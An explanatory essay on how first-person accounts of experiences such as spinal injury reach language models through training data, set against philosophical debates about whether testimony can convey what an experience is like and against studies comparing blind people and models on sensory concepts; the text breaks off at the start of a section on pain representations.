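# Learning about lived experience from first-person accounts in training text

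## How first-person accounts reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers build one from a corpus, an enormous body of existing writing taken mostly from the public web. People use the web to describe illnesses, violent marriages, debts and deaths in the family, so the corpus contains many first-person accounts, in which people describe what they themselves went through. A language model has not lived through any of these things, so the information it gives users about them comes from what people wrote.

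These accounts are hard to count, so the available measures are rough. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted the pages of a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) into 24 formats. Personal blogs, described as "typically relating personal experiences and opinions", were the largest format at 22.9 percent, and comment sections and discussion forums together made up another 8.3 percent. These figures include posts on any subject, whether a new phone or chemotherapy.

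In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, on features such as focalization, the degree to which a passage shows events through a particular person's eyes. Posts from the discussion site Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high, and Wikipedia scored low. Across the whole sample, scores for perspective, emotion and thought were close to the bottom of a five-point scale, even though the researchers had deliberately over-represented narrative. Passages that show a life from the inside are therefore probably a small part of a corpus. Even one percent of three trillion tokens, though, would take a person about five hundred years to read, at eight hours a day and 250 words a minute.

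### An invented post

A thirty-four-year-old woman falls from a ladder, damages her spinal cord, and can no longer move her legs. Fourteen months later, she writes a nine-hundred-word post about the first year after her fall and publishes it under a screen name on a forum for people with spinal injuries.

She writes that her insurer took five months to approve a wheelchair that fitted her. She describes a burning pain, mostly at night, in legs that otherwise feel nothing. She recalls a consultant who explained her prognosis to her husband across the bed she was lying in. Everything he said was accurate, and she is still angry about it. Near the end she writes that most days are now ordinary and some are very good, which she would not have believed in the first month.

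The woman and her post are made up, but each part of the post illustrates something different that a reader might hope to learn from a real one.

### What the terms mean

*Lived experience* is what a person has undergone, rather than read or heard about. The phrase goes back to the nineteenth-century German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines it as personal knowledge gained through first-hand involvement in events. The paper also notes that people working in health and design now often treat it as a form of expertise. The dictionary's definition combines undergoing an event with the knowledge that results. It is better to separate the two, because the difficulty is whether a person or a language model that did not undergo the event can gain that knowledge.

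*Testimony* is telling others something so that they may come to believe it on the teller's word. The post is plainly testimony to the newly injured people the woman wrote it for. Whether it is also testimony to a language model depends on the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares several. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady requires, among other things, that the speaker direct her statement to people who need evidence on the matter, and the woman did not direct hers to a software developer. Jennifer Lackey's account includes "hearer testimony", in which a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying some information, whatever the speaker intended. That fits a post whose author never thought about AI, but it is not obvious that a program whose internal numbers shift during training counts as a hearer. It is safer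 to say that the woman gave testimony and that developers use it as data.

*What-it-is-like knowledge* is knowledge of how an experience feels to the person who has it, in this case how the burning at night feels. Philosophers disagree about whether any description can provide it.

*Experiential moral knowledge* is knowledge of what is good, bad or wrong in a situation, gained by living through it. A visitor on the ward might have seen a courteous doctor giving correct information to a worried family, but the woman knows from lying there that they talked as though she were absent. Feminist philosophers have defended a related idea. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology*, Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that socially marginalized people who engage in political activism are especially likely to come to know the conditions of their marginalization. Her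 claim is narrower, because it is more about social conditions than about right and wrong, and it attributes the knowledge to activism as well as social position.

*Moral understanding* means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to judge new cases. Someone who accepts that the consultant behaved badly without understanding why might not notice the same wrong when a bank clerk addresses all his questions to the friend pushing a customer's wheelchair.

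### From the injury to the post

The chain between the fall from the ladder and a model's answer to a stranger's question about life after a spinal injury has seven links: the event, the decision to write, the form of the account, filtering, pretraining, post-training and the answer. Information can be lost or added at every link.

Even the woman's own memory of the event is incomplete. She was sedated for part of the first week, and she is recalling the rest fourteen months later. Gautam and colleagues stress that reflecting on an experience means interpreting it in retrospect, which differs from perceiving it in the moment. She may now remember the early months as easier than they were, or see a direction in them that they did not have at the time.

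She then decides to write about her experience, though most people in her position do not. Some are too ill or too busy, some do not want to discuss their bladder with strangers, and some have died. If those who post differ from those who don't, the accounts have selection bias, and careful work at later stages cannot recover the accounts that were never written.

The form of an account also affects what it includes. Forum posts tend to follow the forum's conventions, and nine hundred words about a year leave out nearly all of it. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on stories and language models, lists concerns about personal narratives: how tellers present themselves, how reliable they are, and how an experience relates to its reconstruction in words. It singles out posts that ask readers for a moral verdict,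 whose writers have an obvious motive to arrange the facts. But the way an account is written can carry information that its statements do not. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) treats hedging, repetition and emotional detail as possible signs of how a narrator relates to the events. If a narrator returns three times to a scene at a bedside, a reader can learn something from the repetition about how much the scene mattered.

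Johnson and colleagues also found a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between how much a text shows of someone's inner life and how clearly it places the events in a time and location. The woman's post fits this pattern, as it is full of her feelings but never mentions the year or the country. A reader therefore cannot tell which country's insurance system took five months.

### From the post to the model

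What happens next is easiest to follow in a model whose developers have published everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and release the data for each stage of training. Many other developers release a finished model without its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose, including whether they report the make-up of their data in more detail than "internet data" and whether any outsider has direct access to it. Without such detail or access, nobody outside the company can check whether a post like the woman's was in the training data.

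**Filtering.** The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. Little is lost with the duplicates, since a copy remains, but the rules can also remove useful accounts. If the woman had written her post in Portuguese, they would have removed it.

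A small program then scored the remaining pages for quality. The team had trained it to distinguish explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a page scores well when it resembles a helpful answer, which the woman was not trying to write. Wettig and colleagues compared two common filters and found that they changed the share of forums and blogs in opposite directions. FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, cut comment sections and forums from 8.3 to 4.4 percent of the corpus and personal blogs from 22.9 to 16.2 percent. DCLM-fasttext, which scores pages by their similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations, raised those shares to 12.4 and 26.0 percent. Olmo 3's scorer follows the DCLM design, so it may also have favored forum posts.

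The quality score used to filter pages can also determine how often they are repeated in training. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, training leaves out the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and uses the top 5 percent seven times. The team also raised the share of science and software pages because small trial models then did better on tests. Some text is reworded before the model sees it. For a later phase of training, the team had another AI model turn Reddit posts and comments on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 percent of that phase's data. Posts from a support forum would probably not have qualified, but a person's account of a year is lost when it is turned into multiple-choice questions.

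**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The program receives a stretch of text, such as "the consultant explained it all to my", and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. It then adjusts its parameters (billions of internal numbers) so that the token that actually came next, "husband", becomes slightly more probable after words like these. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter phases on selected material. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a later project that is also fully open, kept the same outline but changed the data, continuing the pretraining of its earlier models on a mix of text, images and audio before post-training.

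Pretraining uses the woman's post, without storing it under her name, to adjust the same parameters as everyone else's writing, including that of novelists, insurers and people who have only imagined being paralysed. Details particular to her may have little effect on the model, while a phrase that thousands of people use has a strong one. This can lead to flattening, in which a model portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are. Outsiders' assumptions can also mix with insiders' reports, and pretraining does not label which is which.

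**Post-training.** After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. Asked "What is the first year after a spinal injury like?", it may well produce more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns the model into an assistant with a certain manner and rules. In Olmo 3 it has three steps. The model first trains on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (preference tuning), and finally by trial and error, with a reward for answers that pass a check (reinforcement learning). Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo recipe without the reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs.

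Post-training could remove the woman's anger or the bladder from a model's answer, and it could add a soothing tone and a suggestion to consult a professional. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training and reports, in the words of its subtitle, that "post-training changes how language models read out what they represent". An answer without anger may therefore come from a model that never picked the anger up, or from one that still represents it but no longer expresses it. Researchers can sometimes tell which, because the developers of several open models have released a copy from each stage of training.

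In the last step, a user asks the model a question. The reply depends on the question's wording as well as on the training. It is new text that draws on very many accounts and normally names none of them. Older traditions of testimony kept more careful track of sources. In the Islamic tradition, professional memorizers passed on reports of the prophet's sayings and actions for nearly a millennium, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that a report's authenticity depended on each link in its chain of testimony. A user who reads "many people find that the pain is worse at night" in a model's reply has no such chain to check.

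### Two questions

Can a language model gain experiential moral knowledge from many accounts by people who lived through a situation? It would have to judge correctly what is good, bad or wrong in that situation, including things an outsider would probably miss, and apply those judgments to cases that no account describes. The last condition matters because a model could repeat "talk to the patient, not the relative" merely as a slogan. Philosophers disagree even about whether people should rely on each other's moral testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish pessimists, who see something wrong with relying on it and some of whom think it cannot provide moral knowledge at all, from optimists, who think it is no more problematic than any other testimony.

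Does such text leave a model better or worse informed than one human judge? "Better informed" here means closer to the facts and to what people in the situation report about their own lives. The judge is anyone who has to form a view of somebody else's situation, such as a juror, a doctor or a sister helping to decide about treatment. She can draw on her own life, the people she has known and what she has read, whereas a model has traces of a vast number of accounts, each of which has passed through the whole chain. A model could easily be more accurate than the judge about how long wheelchairs take to arrive and still fail to identify the wrong done at the bedside, so being better informed would not by itself show that moral knowledge had reached the model.

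Neither question is about whether models feel anything. People can learn about paralysis from books, which have no feelings, and a person with strong feelings about paralysis can be quite mistaken about it. Researchers don't need a theory of consciousness to compare a model's answers with what people with spinal injuries say. Feelings could still be relevant, because someone might argue that experiential moral knowledge requires knowing what the experience is like, and that only a being with feelings can know that. If both premises are true, a model without feelings could at most relay moral conclusions that people reached. If either is false, the lack of feelings doesn't settle whether a model can do more than that.

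## Can an account teach what an experience is like?

Many philosophers hold that nobody can learn what an experience is like from other people's words. If they are right, the woman's post cannot teach any reader, whether a language model or her own brother, how the burning in her legs feels. The best-known arguments for this view come from Frank Jackson, David Lewis and L. A. Paul, and each depends on a different premise.

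### Mary, Vegemite and parenthood

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about color vision from black-and-white books and televised lectures. Jackson thought it obvious that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. He used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. He argued that because Mary already knew the physical facts and still learned a further one, some facts are not physical. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, philosophers have published more than a thousand papers on the case. Jackson later became a physicalist.

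Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, turns the story into an argument about testimony that does not depend on whether physicalism is true. In her room, Mary has all the knowledge about seeing red that other people's words could give her. When she leaves, she learns what seeing red is like, so words could not have given her that knowledge. The argument depends mostly on the claim that she learns something, which rests on intuition. The claim that she already had everything words could give her is also open to question, because Jackson stocked the room with science, not with people's own accounts of seeing red. Adding those accounts would probably not change many people's minds about red. It might in the case of a spinal injury, because the woman's post contains a good deal that no neurology textbook does.

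Lewis (1988) argues in *What Experience Teaches* that lessons fail because knowing what an experience is like means having the abilities to remember, imagine and recognize it. Lewis had never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread. Lessons could have given him information about it, but not the ability to imagine its taste, much as a manual alone cannot give someone the ability to ride a bicycle. His argument depends on the premise that such knowledge consists of abilities rather than facts. Faulkner replies that someone who has tasted Vegemite can truthfully report that it tastes yeasty, and a hearer can learn that fact without gaining the ability. Lewis may not have meant to exclude facts altogether, since he used the word "information" in a special sense, as Schwarz points out in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*.

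Lewis called experience the best teacher, but he did not think it was the only possible one. He thought that if magic or some future neuroscience put a man's brain into the state that smelling a skunk produces, the man would know the smell without ever having encountered a skunk. His objection to lessons is therefore that they do not give people an ability they usually get from experience.

Paul, in work from 2014 and 2015, applied the pessimism to major decisions. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have had it, and one of her examples is having a first child. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, reconstructs the central part of her argument as follows:

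1. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child without having had one.
2. You can estimate, even roughly, how good or bad the experience would be for you only if you know what it is like.
3. So you can make that estimate only if you have had a child.

Paul concludes that a couple cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining how it would feel, however carefully they imagine it. Premise 1 draws on the same intuition as the story of Mary. The argument depends more on premise 2, because people routinely make rough estimates from incomplete knowledge. Paul also extends premise 1 to whole lives. She writes that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country and an impoverished woman who has never left her Ethiopian village cannot know what it is like to be each other.

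### Why people read about war

The philosopher Yuri Cath noticed that people act as though first-person accounts can teach readers what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might enlist and politicians who might send them. After racist abuse of the Australian footballer Adam Goodes, the journalist Stan Grant wrote an article telling non-Indigenous readers what such abuse is like. Another book collects 148 first-person reports of experiences such as giving birth and surviving a shark bite. If readers can't learn what these experiences are like from such accounts, it is puzzling that people keep writing and reading them.

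A pessimist could reply that readers learn something else. Paul suggests this in a footnote, though she calls what they learn a "difficult question". Cath doubts that this reply can explain the practice. He gives the example of Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans but never gone to war. In one sense, Sherman does not know what war is like, but it also seems wrong to say that her years of interviews have taught her nothing about what it is like.

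His solution starts from grammar. "She knows what it is like to go to war" has the same form as "she knows where the best coffee is", and in both cases the person knows an answer to a question. An answer to the question about war is a truth of the form "this is a way it feels to go to war". Sherman knows many such truths. But knowing an answer often isn't enough for us to say that someone knows what something is like or where it is, because how they know the answer matters too. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath 2024) gives the example of James, who knows that a certain bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne but knows nothing else about the city center and could not find the shop. Anyone lost with James would say he doesn't know where it is.

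Cath therefore grades knowledge of these answers. A veteran has gold-standard knowledge, because her idea of how war feels comes from attending to her own experience of war. Someone has silver-standard knowledge if her idea comes from attending to her other experiences that resemble war in relevant ways. His example is an ambulance officer who has dealt with badly injured, shocked and sometimes violent people, and then reads Marlantes and sees which parts of her work are similar. Someone has bronze-standard knowledge if she knows truths about how war feels without drawing on either kind of experience.

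This is consistent with both the pessimists' intuition and the readers' habits. Nobody can get gold knowledge from a book, but on Cath's more precise 2024 account of testimony, words can transmit bronze knowledge. A reader can then use it to move toward silver, because it includes which of her own experiences to draw on and how the real thing differs from them. A person can also have more or less bronze knowledge. Suppose two people have studied soldiers' feelings without going to war. If one has read only about guilt and shame, and the other has also read about comradeship and elation in combat, the second knows more about what war is like.

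In the same book, Cath emphasizes abilities more than where they came from. A head chef choosing someone to run the kitchen while she is away wants a cook who can recognize a dish with too much salt and imagine it with more umami, and it does not matter to her how the cook learned to do this. So the ranking of gold above silver is only a rule of thumb. A person with severe aphantasia, who has little or no visual imagery, may have looked around a room many times and still be worse at imagining it than a stranger who has seen one photograph.

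The grades also expose a weakness in Paul's argument, which works only if "know what it is like" means the same thing in both premises. If it means gold-standard knowledge, premise 1 is trivially true but premise 2 is doubtful, because a childless woman who helped to raise her younger brothers could surely make a rough estimate. If it means silver-standard knowledge, premise 2 is plausible but premise 1 is false. This seems a good reply about parenthood, since childless people have experienced many parts of it elsewhere. It works less well for Paul's example of a blind saxophonist who could gain sight through surgery, and Cath accepts that imagination probably can't bridge the gap in such a case.

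### From approximate to exact

In *Knowing What It's Like*, the philosopher Andrew Lee thinks that even a good set of grades is too coarse, because knowledge of what an experience is like varies continuously from approximate to exact. Someone who knows that a seminar starts this afternoon knows approximately when it starts. We would not say that he knows when it starts, but he knows more than someone who has no idea. Lee thinks knowledge of experience works the same way, and that the conversation determines how exact it has to be before we say a person "knows what it is like".

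He makes this precise with "phenomenal possibilities", the candidates for what a given experience might be like. A person's concept of an experience rules out some candidates and leaves others open. Its "purity" is the proportion it rules out, from 0 (none) to 1 (all but one). If there were 1,000 candidates for how the woman's pain feels and a reader's concept ruled out 900, its purity would be 0.9. Nobody can count the candidates for a real pain, so the number only illustrates the idea. A person can know from the concept alone whatever is true of every candidate still open. If all 100 remaining candidates are unpleasant, the reader can know that the pain is unpleasant without knowing which candidate is right.

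Even people who have had an experience seldom know exactly what it is like. Lee imagines a Ms. Scarlet who leaves a black-and-white room for five minutes a day to look at a hundred labeled chips in different shades of red. At first she confuses scarlet with vermilion, but after about a hundred days she hardly ever does. She had already seen scarlet on the first day, so her later improvement can't come from seeing it for the first time. By the same reasoning, the woman with the spinal injury may now know only approximately what her first week in hospital was like. Her knowledge differs from a reader's in degree, though the difference may be very large.

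Lee says little about testimony, but his view clearly allows people to learn part of what an experience is like from words. A reader told of "a burning pain, mostly at night, in legs that otherwise feel nothing" can rule out a dull ache, an itch and a pain that never lets up. Lee's own example is Lewis, who had never tried Vegemite but may still have known that its taste is closer to soy sauce than to milk. On Lee's account, Lewis would then have had very approximate knowledge of what Vegemite tastes like, although it would be odd to say that he knew what it tasted like.

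Two more of Lee's characters illustrate the limits of learning from words. Professor Gray sees only in shades of gray, Professor Black has no eyes, and they are equally expert on color. Lee thinks Gray has a somewhat better grasp of what it is like to see scarlet. If so, the difference comes from what Gray has seen rather than from anything they have read.

### What readers supply

Most optimistic answers to this question rely on the reader's own past experience. Cath borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which Emily knows that Oscar is exploring a cave, imagines herself in his place, and begins to panic. She can then use her own panic as a sample and think that Oscar feels *like this*. She doesn't need a description to convey the feeling because she already has it.

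Faulkner reaches the same conclusion from a theory of testimony. He argues that a hearer can acquire a speaker's knowledge from being told only if the speaker could in principle spell out grounds that would let the hearer know the thing at first hand. A physicist can do that for an equation. A woman who knows how her pain feels has grounds that are available only from her own point of view, and putting them into words produces a description that anyone can read but that no longer contains her point of view. So she cannot give a reader her knowledge of what the pain is like just by telling him about it. She can invite him to imagine her situation, and if his imagination is good enough he may come to know what she knows. But imagination draws on memory. People can imagine a friend playing Beethoven's Fifth on the harmonica without having heard it because they remember the friend, the sound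 of a harmonica and the tune, whereas Mary has no memory of any color to draw on.

A reader of the woman's post may have had bad sunburn and have sat on his foot until it went numb. Following the post, he can try to imagine the burning in the numb leg, but he has never felt both in the same place at once and can't be sure that they combine as he expects. Cath discusses this worry with two cases. He has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road in Melbourne, but he has done each separately and thinks he has a fair idea of what doing both is like. He has never taken psychedelic drugs, and he doubts that he can learn anything useful about eating a kiwifruit on Sydney Road while on a psychedelic from what he knows of the fruit and the road. It is hard to say which case the woman's pain resembles. Burning in a leg that cannot feel a hand placed on it may be unlike anything the reader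 would imagine from sunburn and a numb foot.

Some philosophers suspect that certain simple experiences have no parts, so nothing else a person has felt would help them imagine these experiences. Cath thinks this may be true of seeing red, and he allows that there may be no substitute for having such experiences, apart from Lewis's cases of magic and neuroscience. A year of living with a spinal injury, by contrast, has so many parts that almost any adult has had some of them, such as waiting months for an insurer's decision or lying awake in pain.

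A reader's own experience can mislead him about the scene at the bedside, which seems even easier to understand because most people have at some time heard others discuss them as if they were not in the room. Cath points out that knowing what caving is like for oneself is different from knowing what it is like for a friend with claustrophobia. He also discusses the philosopher Helen Ngo's argument about simulations of racist slights. A white user may come away thinking that the slights are not so bad, because he lacks the history through which a person of color understands them. In the same way, a reader who remembers his parents discussing his school report over his head may decide that the consultant was a little rude. The woman writes that she is still angry fourteen months later, so the reader can tell that his own experience was too mild to show him what hers was like.

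The post can also correct him in the other direction. If he imagines waking tomorrow unable to move his legs, he will imagine something like her first month. Nothing in his own past is likely to suggest that most days in the second year are ordinary, so he has to take her word for it. The account therefore directs the imagination of a reader like him and also gives him facts he would otherwise have got wrong.

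### A learner with no experience to draw on

Mary had at least seen black, white and gray, and had presumably felt hunger and headaches. If a language model has never felt anything, it has no experience to use as a sample, so it cannot have silver-standard knowledge of any experience, including the ones most readers find easy to grasp. There are two views of what such a model could still learn from the woman's post and the many accounts like it.

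On one view, a model gets only descriptive knowledge from first-person accounts. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye retell the story of Mary so that she has worn lenses since birth that let her see only in black and white. She goes to university, talks to people with normal sight and paints her own room in bright colors. Grzankowski and Tye argue that she could think any thought about red before the lenses dissolved on her thirtieth birthday. She could have had every true answer to what seeing red is like and still not have known what it is like, because an answer counts only if the person bases it on her own acquaintance with the color. By that standard, a model could have every true sentence about burning pain and be no nearer to knowing how it feels. Faulkner agrees about the result. He denies that there is any bronze-standard experiential knowledge, and considers what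 Cath calls bronze to be ordinary knowledge about an experience. Cath, by contrast, thinks it can be reasonable to say that a scholar's book shows her "in-depth knowledge" of what war is like, even if she has never been near one.

The other view is that enough descriptions add up to knowledge of structure, meaning how experiences compare with, cause and follow one another. Lee's remark about Vegemite is a small example. Thousands of people with damaged spinal cords have compared their pain with sunburn, electric shocks, frostbite or a tight band, and have written about what sets it off, how long it lasts and how it affects the next day. Each comparison limits what the others can mean. If one writer places her pain between sunburn and frostbite, and another says that his is far worse than any sunburn but just as steady, a learner who knows the structure can work out roughly how the two pains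 are related, even though neither writer has heard of the other. Such a learner could do more than repeat descriptions, and would also be able to notice when a new account does not fit.

However, the relations between experiences do not determine what the experiences are like. A table of distances between towns is enough to draw a map, but the map may be rotated or mirrored, and the table is not enough to tell. Two quite different sets of feelings could likewise share one pattern of similarities and causes. For Cath, someone imagines an experience only if the imagining shares some of its felt qualities, as opposed to "mere structural properties". Lee's theory leaves the most room for partial knowledge, but Lee says that zombies, the philosophers' imaginary beings who are physically like us but have no experiences, arguably could not form even the least pure concept of an experience, since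 they could not think about what anything is like. Lewis had tasted soy sauce and milk, but if a language model, like a zombie, cannot think about what anything is like, the comparison with soy sauce would give it a true sentence about Vegemite without even an approximate grasp of the taste.

The structural view therefore seems right about how much a learner could work out without having an experience, but weaker as an account of knowing what the experience is like. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which knowledge counts as knowing what an experience is like. The structural view also predicts that a learner with only words will get comparisons right, even ones nobody has stated. One obvious way for researchers to test this is to study what blind people know about color.

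Some of what people want from knowing what an experience is like would still be missing. Cath observes that a woman having her first panic attack may recognize it from a list of symptoms she once read without recognizing the feeling, which is new to her. A model could do something similar for someone else. If a user described a pain in his legs that came on at night, the model might correctly tell him that it sounds like the pain many people report after a spinal cord injury. It would be matching his description to theirs, with no feeling of its own to compare with either.

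A model has no past to draw on, which is a small advantage because it cannot underrate the scene at the bedside on the basis of something that happened to it at school. It can still make the same mistake secondhand, because its training text includes guesses about paralysis from people who have only imagined it, based on sunburn, numb feet and the thought of waking up tomorrow unable to walk.

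## What words carry about sight, feeling and pain

Like Mary in her room, people who are blind from birth have never seen red, but they hear sighted people talk about color all their lives. If descriptions can teach how experiences compare, blind people should know which things are red and which colors are alike. Researchers have tested this by giving blind and sighted people the same tasks.

### What blind people know about sight

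*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on how language relates to the body, reports that blind people's concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people, even for objects and events that people typically learn about by sight.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes two experiments that illustrate how blind and sighted people's concepts differ in detail. In the first, Connolly and colleagues found that most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them into groups. In the second, Kim and colleagues found that both blind and sighted participants said elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. One plausible explanation is that people often mention the size of elephants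 but hardly ever compare a bear with a cow. The sorting result is harder to interpret, since a blind person may know that bananas are yellow but ignore their color because it has never helped her find one.

Blind people also seem to learn an object's color more easily when there is a reason for the color. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* summarizes earlier work showing that blind and sighted people agree more about the colors of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose color has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colors of other manufactured objects.

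*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared how people born blind and sighted people judged the similarity of words within several categories of nouns and verbs. The two groups' judgments were correlated in every category. The squared correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for verbs about the mouth but only 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Blind participants also agreed less with one another about birds (an average correlation of 0.19, against 0.44 among the sighted). Most people know birds mainly by sight and sound, but they know mouth actions from performing them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* fits this pattern. Blind participants used fewer silent gestures than sighted ones for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but about as many for objects that people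 can handle.

Blind people seem to learn some comparisons of colors that few speakers ever state. Sighted people tend to think that red is heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age think so too, but less strongly. Language can apparently convey part of this association, and seeing the colors strengthens it.

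Blind and sighted people have very similar concepts of visible events, which suggests that understanding the ordinary meaning of verbs such as "glance" and "stare" does not require visual experience. Some psychologists, however, hold that understanding a word involves partly re-creating the perceptions and actions it describes, which a person born blind could not do for "stare". Their evidence includes brain scans in which reading about color or movement activates visual areas. As *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains, critics reply that much of this evidence is correlational, so the activity may accompany understanding without being necessary for it.

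However, blind people also learn from their own experience. They can feel the shape of a banana and hear a bird, and they know what it is to turn their attention to something. Language models trained only on text are a purer test of what words alone can teach.

### How models rate the senses

Such models also pick up relations among colors. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Abdou and colleagues that language models arrange color words internally in a way that matches how people perceive the colors. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) extends this to emotion, musical pitch and taste. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and at some layers the colors form a ring much like the color wheel. The arrangement of tastes also resembles the human one, but it appears in early layers and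 degrades quickly in later ones.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words, using the instructions that human raters had received. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six covered the senses (including sensations from inside the body), and five covered movement, such as how much a person experiences a thing through actions of the foot or leg. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. It did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. In an earlier version of the work, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the pleasantness ratings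 of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had correlations above 0.90 with human ratings. For the foot and leg, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

Those models are now old, and part of the gap has since closed. In May 2026, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, and the researchers estimate that a second group of people would reach about 0.87. The results for five of the models were as follows:

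| Model | Senses | Movement | Emotion, thought and morality | Social content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The large models now match people better on the senses than on emotion, thought and morality. They remain weak on movement, and larger models are not consistently better at it, although this study had only one movement scale. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Either explanation would matter for the woman with the spinal injury, because much of her post is about how her body no longer moves as it did.

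### Whether images help

Xu and colleagues thought that training on images had helped. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement between these models, and 26 percent between two Google models. But the companies disclosed little about how the models differed in other ways.

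Closer comparisons do not show a clear benefit from training on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when your hands are behind your back. People got 86 percent right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 percent. In four pairs where developers had built an image-trained model on top of a text-only one, the image-trained model scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. In both pairs of Qwen models that Chlapanis and colleagues compared, the text-only version gave ratings closer to people's. The text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the senses, against 0.30 for its image-trained counterpart. This shows that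 a model can give nearly human ratings of the senses without having processed an image. It doesn't prove that images do harm, because the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

High scores on these ratings are evidence that a model has learned which senses a word involves, which is much less than knowing what the sensation is like. A model can also learn the rating task directly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings.

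Models do far worse when nobody tells them which aspect of a word to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each, as psychologists had earlier asked people. Of people's answers, 32.5 percent concerned emotions and other inner states, and 26 percent were mere verbal associations. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 16 and 40 percent. The researchers also measured whether models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. Post-training probably explains part of the gap, since two models came closer to people before it than after.

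The largest gap in these results is now in emotion rather than the senses. Models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but they mention emotion less often than people do when free to choose what to mention. Four-word lists are very different from conversation, but a model with the same tendency could leave out humiliation when a user asks what the first year after a spinal injury is like, because the user didn't ask about it specifically.

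### A pattern for pain

Researchers can also look inside a model for a representation of pain. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. If these lists differ in a consistent way between sentences about pain and other sentences, the difference is called a "direction". Researchers can measure this direction when the model reads new text, or add it to the lists while the model runs.

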